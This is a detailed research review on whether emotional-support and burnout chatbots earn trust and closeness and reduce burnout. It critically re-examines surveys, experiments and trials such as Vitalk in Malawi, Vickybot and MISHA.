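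The study could have missed a change in trust for two other reasons. Its questionnaire was about AI in general and mostly about reliability, with statements such as "I can count on it to be correct all the time". A student could come to believe that ChatGPT was on her side and still reasonably disagree with that statement. Also, 27 of the 52 students chatted in the first week. If chatting had raised their trust permanently, it would have stayed high during the journaling week, and the two weeks would have looked the same. The researchers could not have detected this because they did not measure trust beforehand.

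Ho and colleagues used the same empathy questionnaire as Cox and colleagues. One of its ten items is "I trusted the chatbot", which Ho and colleagues adapted to refer to their system, but they report only the average of all ten. Students may have come to trust this chatbot more while their trust in AI in general stayed the same.

Even taken at face value, the result rules out only a fairly strong effect of empathy on trust. Chatting raised perceived empathy by about 0.7 standard deviations. If each standard deviation of empathy added half a standard deviation of trust, trust should have risen by about 0.35 standard deviations, just above the 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.16 to 0.31. If each added only 0.15, trust should have risen by 0.07 points on the five-point scale, close to the observed rise of 0.05.

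### A survey of people who use AI for emotional support

In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) found a link of about 0.15 between human-likeness and trust. In November 2025 they surveyed 1,343 people in the United States and six European countries who had used chatbots for emotional support. They wrote separate questions about human-likeness, whether the chatbot understood the user's feelings, and whether it seemed to share them.

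The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups questions that people answer in similar ways, and the three sets of questions merged into one factor. People who agreed that "I sometimes feel like I'm talking to a person, not a program" also tended to agree that the chatbot showed emotional involvement in their problems. Amat-Lefort and colleagues named the combined factor "humanlikeness" and kept 11 questions. They dropped the statement that the chatbot was friendly and approachable because it fitted poorly. That statement is the closest to Kim and Sundar's mindless anthropomorphism, so the new scale leaves out most of that kind.

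This need not contradict the five-day experiment, in which perceived empathy rose much more than human-likeness, because two qualities can go together across people without changing together in one person. Tall people tend to be heavier, but gaining weight does not make someone taller. Similarly, people who see chatbots as human-like may also see them as empathetic, even if a week of kind replies raises only the empathy rating. The merged scale suits a survey that compares users, but researchers who used it in an experiment could not tell whether a chatbot had come to seem more human or only kinder.

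The survey analysis related trust to four qualities together. Each coefficient below is the change in trust, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in one quality when the other three stay the same.

| Quality | Coefficient for trust |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.486 |
| Personalisation | 0.261 |
| Human-likeness | 0.153 |
| Perceived bias | −0.111 |

Human-likeness predicted trust much more weakly than privacy did. On its own, it had an estimated correlation of 0.75 with trust, but most of that overlapped with the other qualities. Users who find a chatbot human-like usually also think that it is private and that it remembers what they have told it.

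The coefficient for privacy is probably too high because two of the four privacy statements partly measure trust. One is "I trust the chatbot to handle sensitive information safely", and the other is about feeling safe sharing emotions with it. These statements were bound to predict trust, and because they account for some of the variation in it, the coefficient for human-likeness may be too low. The trust questions are mostly about credible information and honesty, and none is about whether the chatbot cares about the user's wellbeing. Human-likeness might matter more for benevolence, which it was associated with in the Delft models.

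The importance of human-likeness also varied between regions. The coefficients in the next table appear to be unstandardised, meaning that each gives the change in points of trust for a one-point increase in a rating, so they are not directly comparable with those above.

| Region | Privacy | Personalisation | Human-likeness | Perceived bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom and United States | 0.576 | 0.124 (not significant) | 0.303 | −0.037 (not significant) |
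| Italy and Spain | 0.384 | 0.312 | 0.044 (not significant) | −0.332 |
| France, Germany and the Netherlands | 0.459 | 0.471 | 0.139 | 0.034 (not significant) |

Amat-Lefort and colleagues attribute the high figure for Britain and America to culture, suggesting that people there more readily treat machines as social beings. However, the British sample was unusual, since 45 of its 184 members said they had a PhD and 117 were between 25 and 34. The regional difference could partly reflect who answered the survey.

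Human-likeness was associated with trust among users under 45, but not significantly among older users. In the older group, trust also did not significantly predict how often people used chatbots, while perceived benefits, such as round-the-clock availability, were a strong predictor. Older users seem to rely on chatbots without first deciding whether to trust them.

The researchers compared ten relationships across thirteen pairs of groups, which would produce six or seven significant differences by chance alone. They report 26 differences by gender, age, region, education or social status. Most are probably real, but any one of them could be due to chance.

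### Experiments across ten countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on human-likeness and trust, which found no overall effect. In the paper's first study, 1,100 people in ten countries each chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated it as human-like and 75% as conscious.

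The researchers also asked people to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About a third mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% mentioned whether it understood their point of view, and 23% mentioned how fast it replied. Only 5.5% mentioned empathy, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Many people who ticked "conscious" had probably never considered whether the chatbot was conscious before they read the questionnaire. Researchers use direct questions like this to detect mindful anthropomorphism, but the answers may therefore not reflect considered beliefs.

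For the main experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Half the participants got a chatbot with a human icon, a local first name, informal language and varying response times, and the other half got one with a robot icon and a neutral, consistent style. Within each half, the chatbot was either warm and curious about the user or mainly factual.

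The human design alone raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.20 points out of 5, the warm manner alone by 0.18, and the two together by 0.39. The combined effect was about the sum of the separate effects, with no sign that a warm manner worked better with a human name.

The researchers measured behavioural trust with a game in which participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot and had a real incentive to choose well. Participants entrusted almost the same amount to the most human-like version as to the least (*d* = 0.002), although they sent the most human-like version more messages (*d* = 0.25).

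With about 600 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in trust is about −0.11 to 0.12 standard deviations. This rules out all but a small effect of the design itself. But the design raised human-likeness by only about 0.3 standard deviations. If human-likeness affects trust as weakly as the 2026 survey suggests, the expected gain in trust would be about 0.05 standard deviations, too small to detect even with groups this large.

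Results also differed between countries. In Brazil, human-like design led people to report trusting AI more and seeing the chatbot more as a friend. In Japan, the human design without the warm manner reduced both. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be more familiar with human-like machines and quicker to notice a poor imitation. But each version had only about 100 users per country, and the researchers compared three versions on six outcomes in six countries. About five of those 108 comparisons would be significant by chance, so the contrast between Brazil and Japan needs to be replicated.

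Schimmelpfennig and colleagues caution that human-likeness may affect trust differently when people want emotional support in a crisis. Their participants spent only a few minutes with the chatbot, chatting about food and then entrusting points to it. That is very different from telling a chatbot that you can't face going to work, and some users form bonds with theirs over weeks.

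## Felt closeness and its effect on judgement

Degachi and colleagues suspected that students who felt close to the chatbot M overlooked its mistakes and so thought it more competent. If so, users could place undeserved trust in a chatbot because they feel close to it, and an exhausted user might follow its poor advice. Later experiments are relevant to this suspicion, but they measured closeness in different ways and in very different conversations.

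### Measuring closeness to a program

The Delft students chose from seven pairs of circles, a scale that Arthur Aron, Elaine Aron and Danny Smollan published in 1992 for relationships between people. One circle stands for the respondent and the other for the partner, and more overlap means more closeness. People give similar answers two weeks apart (*r* = 0.86), according to Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. The scale takes seconds to complete, so researchers can use it every day.

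The overlapping circles do not show why a user feels close to a chatbot. A student might choose two circles that overlap heavily because the chatbot comforts her, has a lot of information about her, or repeats her own opinions back to her. Researchers also have only the user's answer, whereas they can ask both people in a friendship and compare what they say.

Psychotherapy researchers usually measure the working alliance between therapist and client, which is broader than felt closeness. *The Effects of Health Care Chatbot Personas With Different Social Roles* (Nißen, 2022) describes the alliance's three parts, each of which is harder to interpret when the partner is a program.

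| Part of the alliance | With a therapist | Difficulty with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Both agree on what the client wants to change | The chatbot may accept any goal the user names |
| Tasks | Both agree on how to work towards it | The chatbot may drop an exercise as soon as the user objects |
| Bond | The client feels liked, understood and safe | The chatbot can write kind sentences without liking anyone |

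Agreement with a therapist is informative because the therapist could have disagreed. A person interviewed about chatbots for social anxiety said that with a chatbot "you are the controller of the answer", whereas a human therapist can push back. A high agreement score may therefore mean only that the chatbot rarely disagrees. Nißen cites a study of 36,070 users of the mental health chatbot Woebot which found that an alliance can develop within five days, but the scores alone cannot show whether users and chatbot worked anything out together.

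In Nißen's description, the bond includes trust, sympathy and familiarity, so a study that correlates bond with trust will find a link partly by definition. The circles do not have this problem.

### What makes people feel close to a chatbot

Self-disclosure is central to theories of human friendship, which hold that two people become close by gradually telling each other more personal things. Chatbot designers have tried to copy this and other sources of closeness. In *The Impact of Interpersonal Closeness Cues in Text-Based Healthcare Chatbots*, Kowatsch, Nißen and colleagues (2018) listed twelve features that might make a health chatbot feel closer. They included small talk, humour, empathy, self-disclosure, a formal or informal "you", and continuity between conversations. The researchers combined these features into four characters, from the most distant to the closest: an institution,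 an expert, a peer, and a version of the user's own inner voice.

Degachi and colleagues cited the 2018 paper when they suggested that closeness may keep users engaged, but that paper only described a planned experiment and had no results. Nißen reported the results in 2022. Among the 202 people randomly assigned a character, which character they got made no significant overall difference to their bond with the chatbot or their intention to use it (*p* = 0.87).

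People aged 40 or over gave higher ratings to the peer and the inner voice, while younger people preferred the expert and the institution, a difference that the average doesn't show. If that holds for students, a burnout chatbot that sounds like a friend may do worse with them than one that sounds like a professional.

Another 49 people chose their own character. Those who chose the peer reported a stronger bond with it than those who had been given it (5.28 versus 4.54). Nißen counts this in favour of letting users choose, but the people who chose the peer probably already preferred peers, which could explain the stronger bond. It would be fairer to ask everyone which character they prefer and then give only half of them their choice.

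Repeated contact may also increase closeness. In August 2020, *Connect With Me* (Christoforakos, Feicht and colleagues, 2021) had 58 people talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, for at least five minutes a day over two weeks. Among the 24 people who answered on both the first and the last day, average closeness on the circle scale rose from 1.82 to 2.31 out of 7. Nearly all of the rise came in the first three days. Daily use fell from about 19 minutes to 8 during the study, so part of the early interest was probably novelty.

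People who described more intimate conversations felt more connected to Replika at the end of the study (*r* = 0.59), as did those who used it for longer (*r* = 0.39). Christoforakos and colleagues suggest that regular interaction can foster connectedness. But the correlations could also arise because people who liked Replika from the start talked to it longer and told it more. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because Replika in 2020 was far less capable than current language models, and even regular users' ratings stayed near the distant end of the scale.

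A better chatbot can respond to what a user has just said. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in which people felt closer to chatbots that replied warmly, apparently because they felt understood and validated. Memory may also affect closeness. In mid-2024 interviews for *Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), people complained that chatbots had no long-term memory, which can leave a user starting from scratch each time. Many assistants can now store details between conversations. A student who no longer has to explain her thesis every evening may feel closer to the chatbot, or may just find it more convenient.

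### Closeness to human and AI partners

Kleinert and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of human and AI partners, in two experiments with 492 students in Germany. Each participant answered eight questions and, after each one, read a partner's answer to the same question. Some participants got small-talk questions, while others got personal ones, such as what they valued most in a friendship.

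The researchers had collected the partners' answers beforehand. Half came from six students who had answered in a laboratory, and half from PaLM 2, an older Google model, which wrote as six invented students. In the first experiment, everybody believed they were talking to another person. Participants rated closeness on a version of the circle scale with nine pictures:

| Questions | Human answers | AI answers | Difference (*p*) |
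|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 4.33 | 3.82 | 0.091 |
| Personal | 3.85 | 4.48 | 0.028 |

After personal questions, participants felt closer to the invented students than to the real ones. Kleinert and colleagues attribute this to self-disclosure, because the AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people. Participants also felt closer to partners whose answers contained more of these words (*r* = 0.24).

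This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm with only twelve partners. The six AI partners disclosed far more than the six humans, so any other difference between their answers, such as polish or cheerfulness, would also correlate with closeness. According to the paper's discussion, participants also felt closer when they themselves disclosed more, but this link was not significant in the paper's own analysis (*r* = 0.12, *p* = 0.14).

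The real students may also have been unusually guarded because they knew that somebody in the same room would later read their answers, whereas embarrassment could not affect the model's answers. The result therefore shows that an AI can seem more open than a wary stranger, which is a weaker finding than if it had seemed more open than a friend or a therapist.

Closeness rose by about one point on the scale in every group, even though none of the partners' answers responded to what participants had written. People can therefore begin to feel close to a partner without getting a responsive reply, apparently just from reading the partner's personal answers after giving their own.

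In the second experiment, Kleinert and colleagues told some people that their partner was an AI, whether or not it was. These people felt less close to their partner at the end than those who thought their partner was human (3.72 versus 4.17, *p* = 0.028). But closeness had risen by similar amounts in both groups (1.03 and 1.21 points), so more than half of the final gap must have existed before the main questions began. The AI label seems to have lowered people's initial closeness more than it slowed its growth. The researchers compared only the final ratings because they considered people's initial attitudes to AI part of what they were studying.

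The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", but "only" is too strong. The averages imply that the AI's lead shrank from 0.63 points to less than 0.1 under the AI label, but the test of whether the label changed the lead was not significant (*p* = 0.155).

An honest support chatbot is always labelled as AI, so the smaller figures are more relevant to burnout. The researchers also excluded people with mental health problems, and some exhausted users may react differently. They had planned to measure trust with a money game, but nearly half the participants entrusted the maximum amount to their partner, which left too little variation to analyse.

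### Does closeness hide mistakes?

For the Delft suggestion to be right, closeness would have to raise judged competence even when the chatbot performs equally well for everyone. A correlation between the two is not enough to show this. Users who feel close would also have to notice fewer mistakes, or mind them less, and so overrate the chatbot. The Delft researchers could not check this without a record of M's mistakes.

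Competence could just as easily produce closeness, because users feel understood when a chatbot interprets their messages correctly. If so, students whose conversations went smoothly had good reason to rate M highly on both and to trust it.

The closest thing to a test is an experiment with 193 South Korean students, reported in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026). Each student had one scripted session about academic stress, relationships and time management with an AI counsellor called Cure, and replied by pressing buttons. Cure gave everyone equivalent information but presented a hurtful experience in one of three ways: as a plain fact, as something another person had told it during its counselling work (low disclosure), or as something it had itself lived through and suffered from (high disclosure). Cure appeared either as a faceless device or with a photograph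 of a woman.

The students rated how close they felt to Cure and how skilled a counsellor it was, both from 1 to 7. The paper calls the second rating "trust", but its questions are about competence.

| Appearance and change in disclosure | Change in closeness | Change in judged competence |
|---|---|---|
| Device, none to low | +0.96 | +0.25 (not significant) |
| Device, low to high | −0.76 | −0.77 (not significant) |
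| Photograph, none to high | +1.21 | +1.07 |

The last row supports part of the Delft suggestion. With a woman's photograph, Cure seemed closer and more competent when it claimed to have suffered, although its information was no better. The first row is evidence against it, because closeness rose by almost a point while judged competence hardly changed. Averaged over both appearances, disclosure raised closeness but had no significant effect on competence (*p* = 0.142).

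Even the last row does not show that closeness caused the higher rating. People may think a counsellor who has lived through a problem knows more about it, whether or not they feel close to the counsellor. Because Cure's script contained no deliberate mistakes, the experiment could not show whether users who feel close to a chatbot overlook its mistakes.

The figures for the device with low disclosure also need caution. Jang and colleagues removed 21 people from that group because an unusual number of responses had arrived within a short time and differed from the rest. They had good reason to be suspicious, but this group of 31 gave the device its highest ratings, a pattern the researchers had not predicted.

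Students did not rate the deeper disclosures as more inappropriate, even from the device. Their dislike may have come from hearing a machine claim to have suffered. Users may therefore accept no more than modest disclosure from a chatbot with no human face.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would vary closeness and competence independently. Half the participants would first have a friendly conversation with the chatbot about hobbies, and the other half an equally long but impersonal one. This first conversation would avoid the topic of stress so that the chatbot wouldn't seem to have relevant experience. Everyone would then have a scripted session about burnout, with either one planted mistake or six. Some mistakes would be obvious, such as misreading a message, and others would sound like good advice.

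Afterwards, participants would fill in the circle scale, rate the chatbot's competence, and go through the transcript marking anything that seemed wrong. The two explanations predict different results:

| What the researchers change | If closeness hides mistakes | If competence earns closeness |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly first conversation | Users rate the chatbot as more competent and mark fewer mistakes | Neither changes |
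| Six mistakes instead of one | Ratings of competence fall less among users who had the friendly conversation | Users feel less close |

Both explanations could be partly right. Users might also mark just as many mistakes after the friendly conversation but still rate the chatbot higher. They would then be forgiving its mistakes, which is less dangerous than missing them, because a user who notices bad advice can ignore it.

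The experiment would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3 standard deviation effect of the friendly conversation on judged competence. It would need about 1,400 to have the same chance of detecting that this effect was 0.3 standard deviations larger with six mistakes than with one.

### Emotional trust and trust in information

A user can trust a chatbot emotionally without trusting its facts. Wang and colleagues drew this distinction from a survey of 159 people, mostly young adults, and interviews with 17 of them about using chatbots for social anxiety. Interviewees with severe symptoms mostly described emotional trust. They felt safe because the chatbot would not judge them, and one said she rehearsed her words before seeing her therapist. Those with milder symptoms talked more about the chatbot's accuracy, invented references and poor memory.

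Emotional trust in a chatbot is similar to believing that it is benevolent, but not quite the same. Someone may confide in a chatbot because it cannot sneer at them, even if they don't believe it will protect their wellbeing.

One interviewee named her chatbot Alyssa, told it they were friends, and found it "almost like an older sister". She thought people who feel an emotional bond are "more inclined to accept and believe" what they hear, even from a chatbot. The Delft researchers feared something similar, but she saw it as a benefit.

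The evidence linking severe symptoms to emotional trust comes only from the interviews. The survey's six questions about trust all measured a single factor, so they could not separate the two kinds of trust. People with severe symptoms were more willing to use chatbots, and people who were more willing trusted them more, but neither finding shows which kind of trust is linked to severe symptoms. Most respondents were also imagining what using a chatbot would be like. Only nine of the 111 with signs of social anxiety had used one for it.

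Choi, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Voice*, found that a stronger bond often left trust unchanged. They gave 26 women with eating disorders two chatbots for ten days each, in random order. Both ran on GPT-4 and offered similar support, but one also told first-person stories about recovering from an eating disorder. The women knew these stories were simulated.

| Which chatbot was better for | The one with recovery stories | The one without | No difference |
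|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | 18 | 2 | 6 |
| Emotional support | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Information | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Trust | 7 | 5 | 14 |

The stories clearly strengthened the bond, but most women trusted both chatbots equally or trusted the plainer one more. One woman compared the plain chatbot to a dictionary and the other to someone with lived experience, and found both credible. The sample is too small to rule out a modest average effect on trust. Some women said that feeling understood made the advice more believable, so their emotional trust seems to have increased their trust in the information.

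Burnout support involves both kinds of trust. A doctoral student who tells a chatbot that she has written nothing for a month needs to feel safe saying so. If she then asks whether her exhaustion might be depression, she needs a correct answer, and her relief at having confided in the chatbot is no evidence that the answer is correct.

### Should designers try to increase closeness?

The best argument for closeness comes from human therapy. Nißen describes the link between a good working alliance and successful treatment as robust, and clients with a good alliance are also more likely to stay in treatment. A client who feels safe can admit what she is ashamed of, try an uncomfortable exercise, and come back after a bad week. Users of a burnout chatbot need to be able to do these things too.

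Improvement in therapy is linked to the whole alliance, which includes agreement on goals and tasks, and a chatbot may offer only the bond. Part of the link may also exist because clients who are getting better have a reason to like their therapist. A therapist can also use what a client confides to change the treatment, while a scripted chatbot sends everyone the same breathing exercise whatever they disclose.

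A stronger bond does not guarantee more use. Choi's participants exchanged fewer message pairs a day with the chatbot that told recovery stories (3.9) than with the plainer one (5.0). However, use of the plainer chatbot fell over time among 12 women, compared with 6 for the storytelling chatbot, so the stories may have helped hold their interest.

Degachi and colleagues warn that developers could deliberately make users feel closer to a chatbot without making it more capable. The later studies show that this takes little effort. Choi and colleagues changed only the instructions to the language model, and Jang and colleagues used only a stock photograph and fictional suffering.

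One of Choi's participants told the chatbot that she often felt like dying, and asked whether it had ever felt that way. It replied that it had, and recommended music as a way to express her feelings. She wrote back, "Oh, you went through that too!" A developer who measured only how close users felt to the chatbot would count this exchange as a success.

Closeness is worth pursuing if it leads people to do something that helps them, such as finishing an exercise or telling a doctor about their symptoms. Developers can test this by giving some users a warmer version of the same chatbot and comparing how many people in each group do so. They should also plant a few mistakes in both versions, because the warmer one may also lead more people to follow bad advice.

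## Whether burnout chatbots reduce burnout

Users can trust a chatbot that does not reduce their burnout. Few studies have measured burnout in chatbot users. Kleinau, Lamba and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a chatbot in improving the mental wellbeing of health workers*, ran a large randomised trial in Malawi. Anmella, Sanabra and colleagues (2023), in *Vickybot, a Chatbot for Anxiety-Depressive Symptoms and Work-Related Burnout in Primary Care*, tested a chatbot in Barcelona without a comparison group. The Czech pilot by Lipsova and colleagues had a comparison group but did not follow that group up.

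| Chatbot | Who took part | Comparison | Completed burnout follow-up | Burnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitalk, Malawi | About 1,500 health workers | Links to self-help pages | 502 | Fell 0.58 points more than in the comparison group (not significant) |
| Vickybot, Spain | 34 patients and health workers | None | 9 after two weeks, 2 after four | Fell among the nine |
| Czech chatbot | 30 factory and office staff | None at follow-up | 10 | Fell in six |

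None of these studies shows that a chatbot reduces burnout, although the Malawi result is compatible with a small benefit.

### The Vitalk trial in Malawi

Vitalk is an app in which an on-screen assistant called Viki leads users through conversations and exercises. The version in Malawi was scripted and could not interpret free text. Psychologists and other health professionals wrote its conversations, which drew on cognitive behavioural therapy. Users chose two of five themes (anxiety, depression, stress, relationships and COVID-19) and spent four weeks on each. Burnout was not one of the themes. The comparison group received a web page with links to four self-help resources.

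The trial ran for eight weeks in late 2021. The number of people randomised is 1,584 in the abstract but 1,493 in the results section. According to the abstract, 511 people completed the anxiety questionnaire at both the start and the end. For burnout, the number was 502.

Kleinau and colleagues used the full Oldenburg Burnout Inventory, on which scores run from 16 to 64. Average burnout fell in both groups:

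| Group | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitalk | 38.84 | 36.63 | −2.21 |
| Web links | 38.00 | 36.55 | −1.45 |

Burnout in the comparison group fell by about two thirds as much as it did among Vitalk users, so the chatbot probably didn't cause most of the improvement. In the researchers' statistical model, burnout fell 0.58 points more with Vitalk than in the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.32 points more to 0.15 points less, so the result is consistent with no effect.

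Even if the estimate of 0.58 is right, the effect is small, at about 0.10 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen Vitalk user would do better than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Some descriptions of the trial are more favourable than its figures. *Vitalk Chatbot Helps Improve Malawi Health Workers' Mental Health*, by University Research Co. (URC), which led the research, reports a "significant positive effect on anxiety, depression, and burnout". The published result for burnout is not significant, though URC was summarising an earlier preprint and the analysis may have changed. Kleinau and colleagues also call the effect of treatment "medium", but they are comparing Vitalk users' scores before and after the trial, which includes improvement that would have happened without Vitalk.

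Vitalk's best result was a fall in the share of users with moderate or high burnout from 78% to 60%, compared with a fall from 74% to 65% in the comparison group. However, the moderate category begins at 36 points, very close to the average score, so a small change in scores can move many people across that threshold.

The trial has clearer results for depression and resilience. Depression fell by 0.68 points more with Vitalk (interval 0.21 to 1.15). The chatbot may therefore have helped people in ways other than reducing burnout. Burnout may be harder to reduce in eight weeks, or a chatbot may need to address it directly.

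### How unequal dropout could have biased the result

Only 29% of the people assigned to Vitalk completed the anxiety questionnaire at both the start and the end, compared with 40% of those assigned to the web links. The burnout analysis had a similar gap, with 211 people in the Vitalk group and 291 in the web-links group. Kleinau and colleagues left out everyone who had not completed both questionnaires.

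They consider this reasonable because technical problems caused much of the loss, and because the two groups still had similar ages, jobs and workplaces. In a closing survey, 27% of Vitalk users said the app had been difficult to download and install. But a nurse coming off a night shift is more likely to give up on an app that won't install than a colleague who has had a day off, so the two groups could still differ in how tired their remaining members were.

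A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If dropout had been equal, about 80 more people would have finished in the Vitalk group. Suppose that their burnout would not have changed at all:

1. Burnout in the comparison group fell by 1.45 points.
2. With an advantage of 0.58, burnout among the 211 Vitalk users fell by 2.03 points.
3. Adding 80 people with no change gives an average fall of 211 × 2.03 / 291 = 1.47 points.
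4. The advantage of Vitalk shrinks from 0.58 points to 0.02.

The benefit would disappear even if the missing people's burnout had stayed the same. The missing data could also make the benefit look too small. If the 80 had left because they felt better, and their burnout had fallen by 4 points, the true advantage would be about 1.12 points.

The starting scores suggest that dropout changed the groups. Random assignment should make two large groups nearly equal, but the Vitalk users in the analysis began with burnout scores 0.84 points higher than the other group, a statistically significant difference. By the end, the two averages were almost identical. Vitalk's apparent advantage therefore comes from its users' higher starting scores, and unusually high scores tend to fall when measured again, even without treatment.

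Researchers can allow for this by predicting people's final scores from their starting scores. If each extra point at the start predicts 0.6 points at the end, the Vitalk group should have finished 0.50 points above the comparison group. It finished 0.08 points above, an advantage of 0.42 points. Subtracting one group's raw change from the other's gives a larger advantage of 0.76 points.

A burnout questionnaire on paper at the closing workshops might have avoided much of this uncertainty, because it could have included people who had never got the app to work. At those workshops, 515 people from the Vitalk group answered an anonymous survey about their experience, more than twice the number in the burnout analysis.

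### Two small pilots

Vickybot asked users about anxiety, depression and burnout, then recommended some of its 12 short modules, two of which dealt with work stress and burnout. Doctors and occupational health staff in Barcelona offered it to more than 300 primary care patients and hospital workers with mental health problems. Of these, 130 received an invitation by text message and 34 completed the first questionnaires.

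Among the nine participants who answered again after two weeks, burnout had fallen significantly (*p* = 0.04), but anxiety and depression had not. Anmella and colleagues describe this as potential effectiveness, which is generous because they measured burnout with only two questions, both about emotional exhaustion. They also tested three outcomes, and correcting for that would lower the significance threshold to 0.017, which the burnout result does not meet.

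Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the nine would have improved anyway. Twenty-eight of the original 34 were taking psychiatric drugs, which may have helped. People who were already recovering may also have found it easier to keep answering.

Vickybot's clearest benefit came from its suicide alerts, though this depended on having staff ready to call. Three users triggered alerts, and the research team phoned all of them within eight hours. One had already taken an overdose, and the team sent him to an emergency department.

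Lipsova and colleagues, by contrast, excluded people with severe burnout because they thought the chatbot might not be safe for them. They surveyed staff at two Czech manufacturing companies, whose burnout averaged 51 on a scale from 14 to 98, and selected 30 people with an average of 43, close to the national average. Over eight weeks, 22 of the 30 used the chatbot, five of them very actively.

Ten people completed the follow-up questionnaire, and the paper gives detailed scores for three of them:

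| Respondent | Total burnout | Physical fatigue | Cognitive weariness | Emotional exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 to 33 | 21 to 11 | 17 to 13 | 3 to 9 |
| B | 35 to 25 | 21 to 13 | 10 to 6 | 4 to 6 |
| C | 60 to 57 | 24 to 23 | 23 to 21 | 13 to 13 |

Emotional exhaustion rose in two of the three respondents, even though their total scores fell. Lipsova and colleagues suggest that talking to the chatbot made people more aware of their feelings. A simpler explanation is that both respondents' exhaustion scores started so low that any change was likely to be an increase. The lowest possible exhaustion score is 3, so respondent A could not have improved and respondent B could have improved by only one point.

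The fall in physical fatigue may simply reflect summer holidays. Staff completed the first questionnaire in April or May and the last in August, when many had probably just been on holiday. The comparison group, which received a video about stress and burnout, could have shown whether people without the chatbot were also less tired by August. But the researchers sent the follow-up questionnaire only to the 30 people with access to the chatbot.

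The pilot excluded people with severe burnout, which was a sensible precaution in a first test. It therefore cannot show whether the chatbot would help or harm the people who most need support.

### Liking a chatbot without using it

Vickybot received an average of 6.53 out of 7 for usability and satisfaction, but only eight people answered the questionnaire, and only two of the original 34 were still using the chatbot after four weeks. People who found it useless had little reason to stay and rate it. In an earlier test, healthy volunteers complained that Vickybot often failed to understand them. Students in the Delft experiment had a similar complaint about M.

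The Malawi trial gives another reason to distrust such ratings. In its closing survey, 92% of Vitalk users and 95% of the comparison group said they had benefited, though the comparison group had opened their web links on an average of about two days in eight weeks. People seem to rate almost any free help favourably.

*AI Chatbots for Psychological Health for Health Professionals* (Baek, Cha and Han, 2025) reviewed ten studies, only four of which measured psychological outcomes. Only two, those of Vitalk and Vickybot, measured burnout. Baek, Cha and Han write that burnout fell significantly in both, but their own table describes the Vitalk result as borderline. The Vitalk result was not significant, and the Vickybot result came from nine people without a comparison group.

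Engagement varied widely among the other studies in the review. Health workers in Singapore completed an average of 10.9 sessions with Wysa over nearly four weeks. At the University of California, San Francisco, about 11% of employees opened a chatbot that screened them and directed them to services. Of 1,783 employees in distress, 708 asked for help in person. A chatbot like this could be valuable if it brings people to a therapist sooner, even if it doesn't reduce burnout by itself.

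Baek and colleagues also argue that dropout is not always a failure, because people may leave once they have what they came for, such as a breathing exercise. This is a fair point, but it does not seem to explain most of the dropout in Malawi. When Vitalk users gave reasons for not using the app more, 45% said they had no time and 30% said it took too long to work with. Burnt-out people are likely to be short of time, so a programme that requires daily sessions may lose the users it is meant for.

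### Trials that measured stress instead

Chatbots have done better against stress than against burnout, perhaps because ordinary stress is shorter-lived.

The largest effect comes from a trial in Taiwan, *Effectiveness of a Chatbot-Based Internet-Support-Coping-Caring Intervention in Improving Sleep Quality* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which randomised 85 nurses and analysed 80. Over six weeks, perceived stress (scored from 0 to 56) fell from 26.7 to 21.0 in the chatbot group and rose from 24.7 to 27.0 in the comparison group. Sleep, anxiety and depression also improved more with the chatbot.

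The difference in stress is more than one and a half standard deviations, based on the spread of baseline scores. That is surprisingly large for a chatbot, but the nurses also had weekly contact with a research coordinator, daily messages from the lead researcher, sleep diaries, and videos on relaxation and exercise. Human contact may explain much of the effect, as well as the unusually low dropout of about 6%. To find out what the chatbot contributed, researchers would have to give both groups the same contact and only one group the chatbot.

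MISHA, a scripted stress coach for Swiss students, ran without human involvement. Its 12 sessions covered topics such as relaxation, time management and exam anxiety. In *A Chatbot-Delivered Stress Management Coaching for Students (MISHA App)*, Ulrich, Lienhard and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 140 students, half to start at once and half to wait 40 days. Nearly nine in ten were studying psychology.

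Among those who completed both questionnaires, stress fell from 28.4 to 24.2 with MISHA and from 28.4 to 27.6 on the waiting list. At the end, the groups differed by 0.60 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.01). In an analysis of everyone randomised, stress was about 12% lower with MISHA than expected without it (interval 5% to 18%).

As in Malawi, fewer people finished in the chatbot group (42 of 70) than in the comparison group (56 of 70), but dropout affects this result less. If another 14 people had finished in the MISHA group with no change in stress, its advantage would have shrunk from 3.4 points to 2.4, whereas Vitalk's would have disappeared. A larger concern is that students on a waiting list know they are getting nothing and may therefore rate their stress higher.

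Ulrich and colleagues also asked MISHA's users about their working alliance with the chatbot. Students with a stronger alliance did not improve significantly more on any outcome, and the highest correlation between alliance and improvement was 0.22. With only 42 students, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is about −0.09 to 0.49, so the study could easily have missed a real link. Still, the result does not support the idea that a chatbot has to build a strong bond with users before it can reduce their stress.

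### Chatbots built on language models

A language model can respond to what users say, which might keep them interested for longer than a script would. The first small studies have not shown this.

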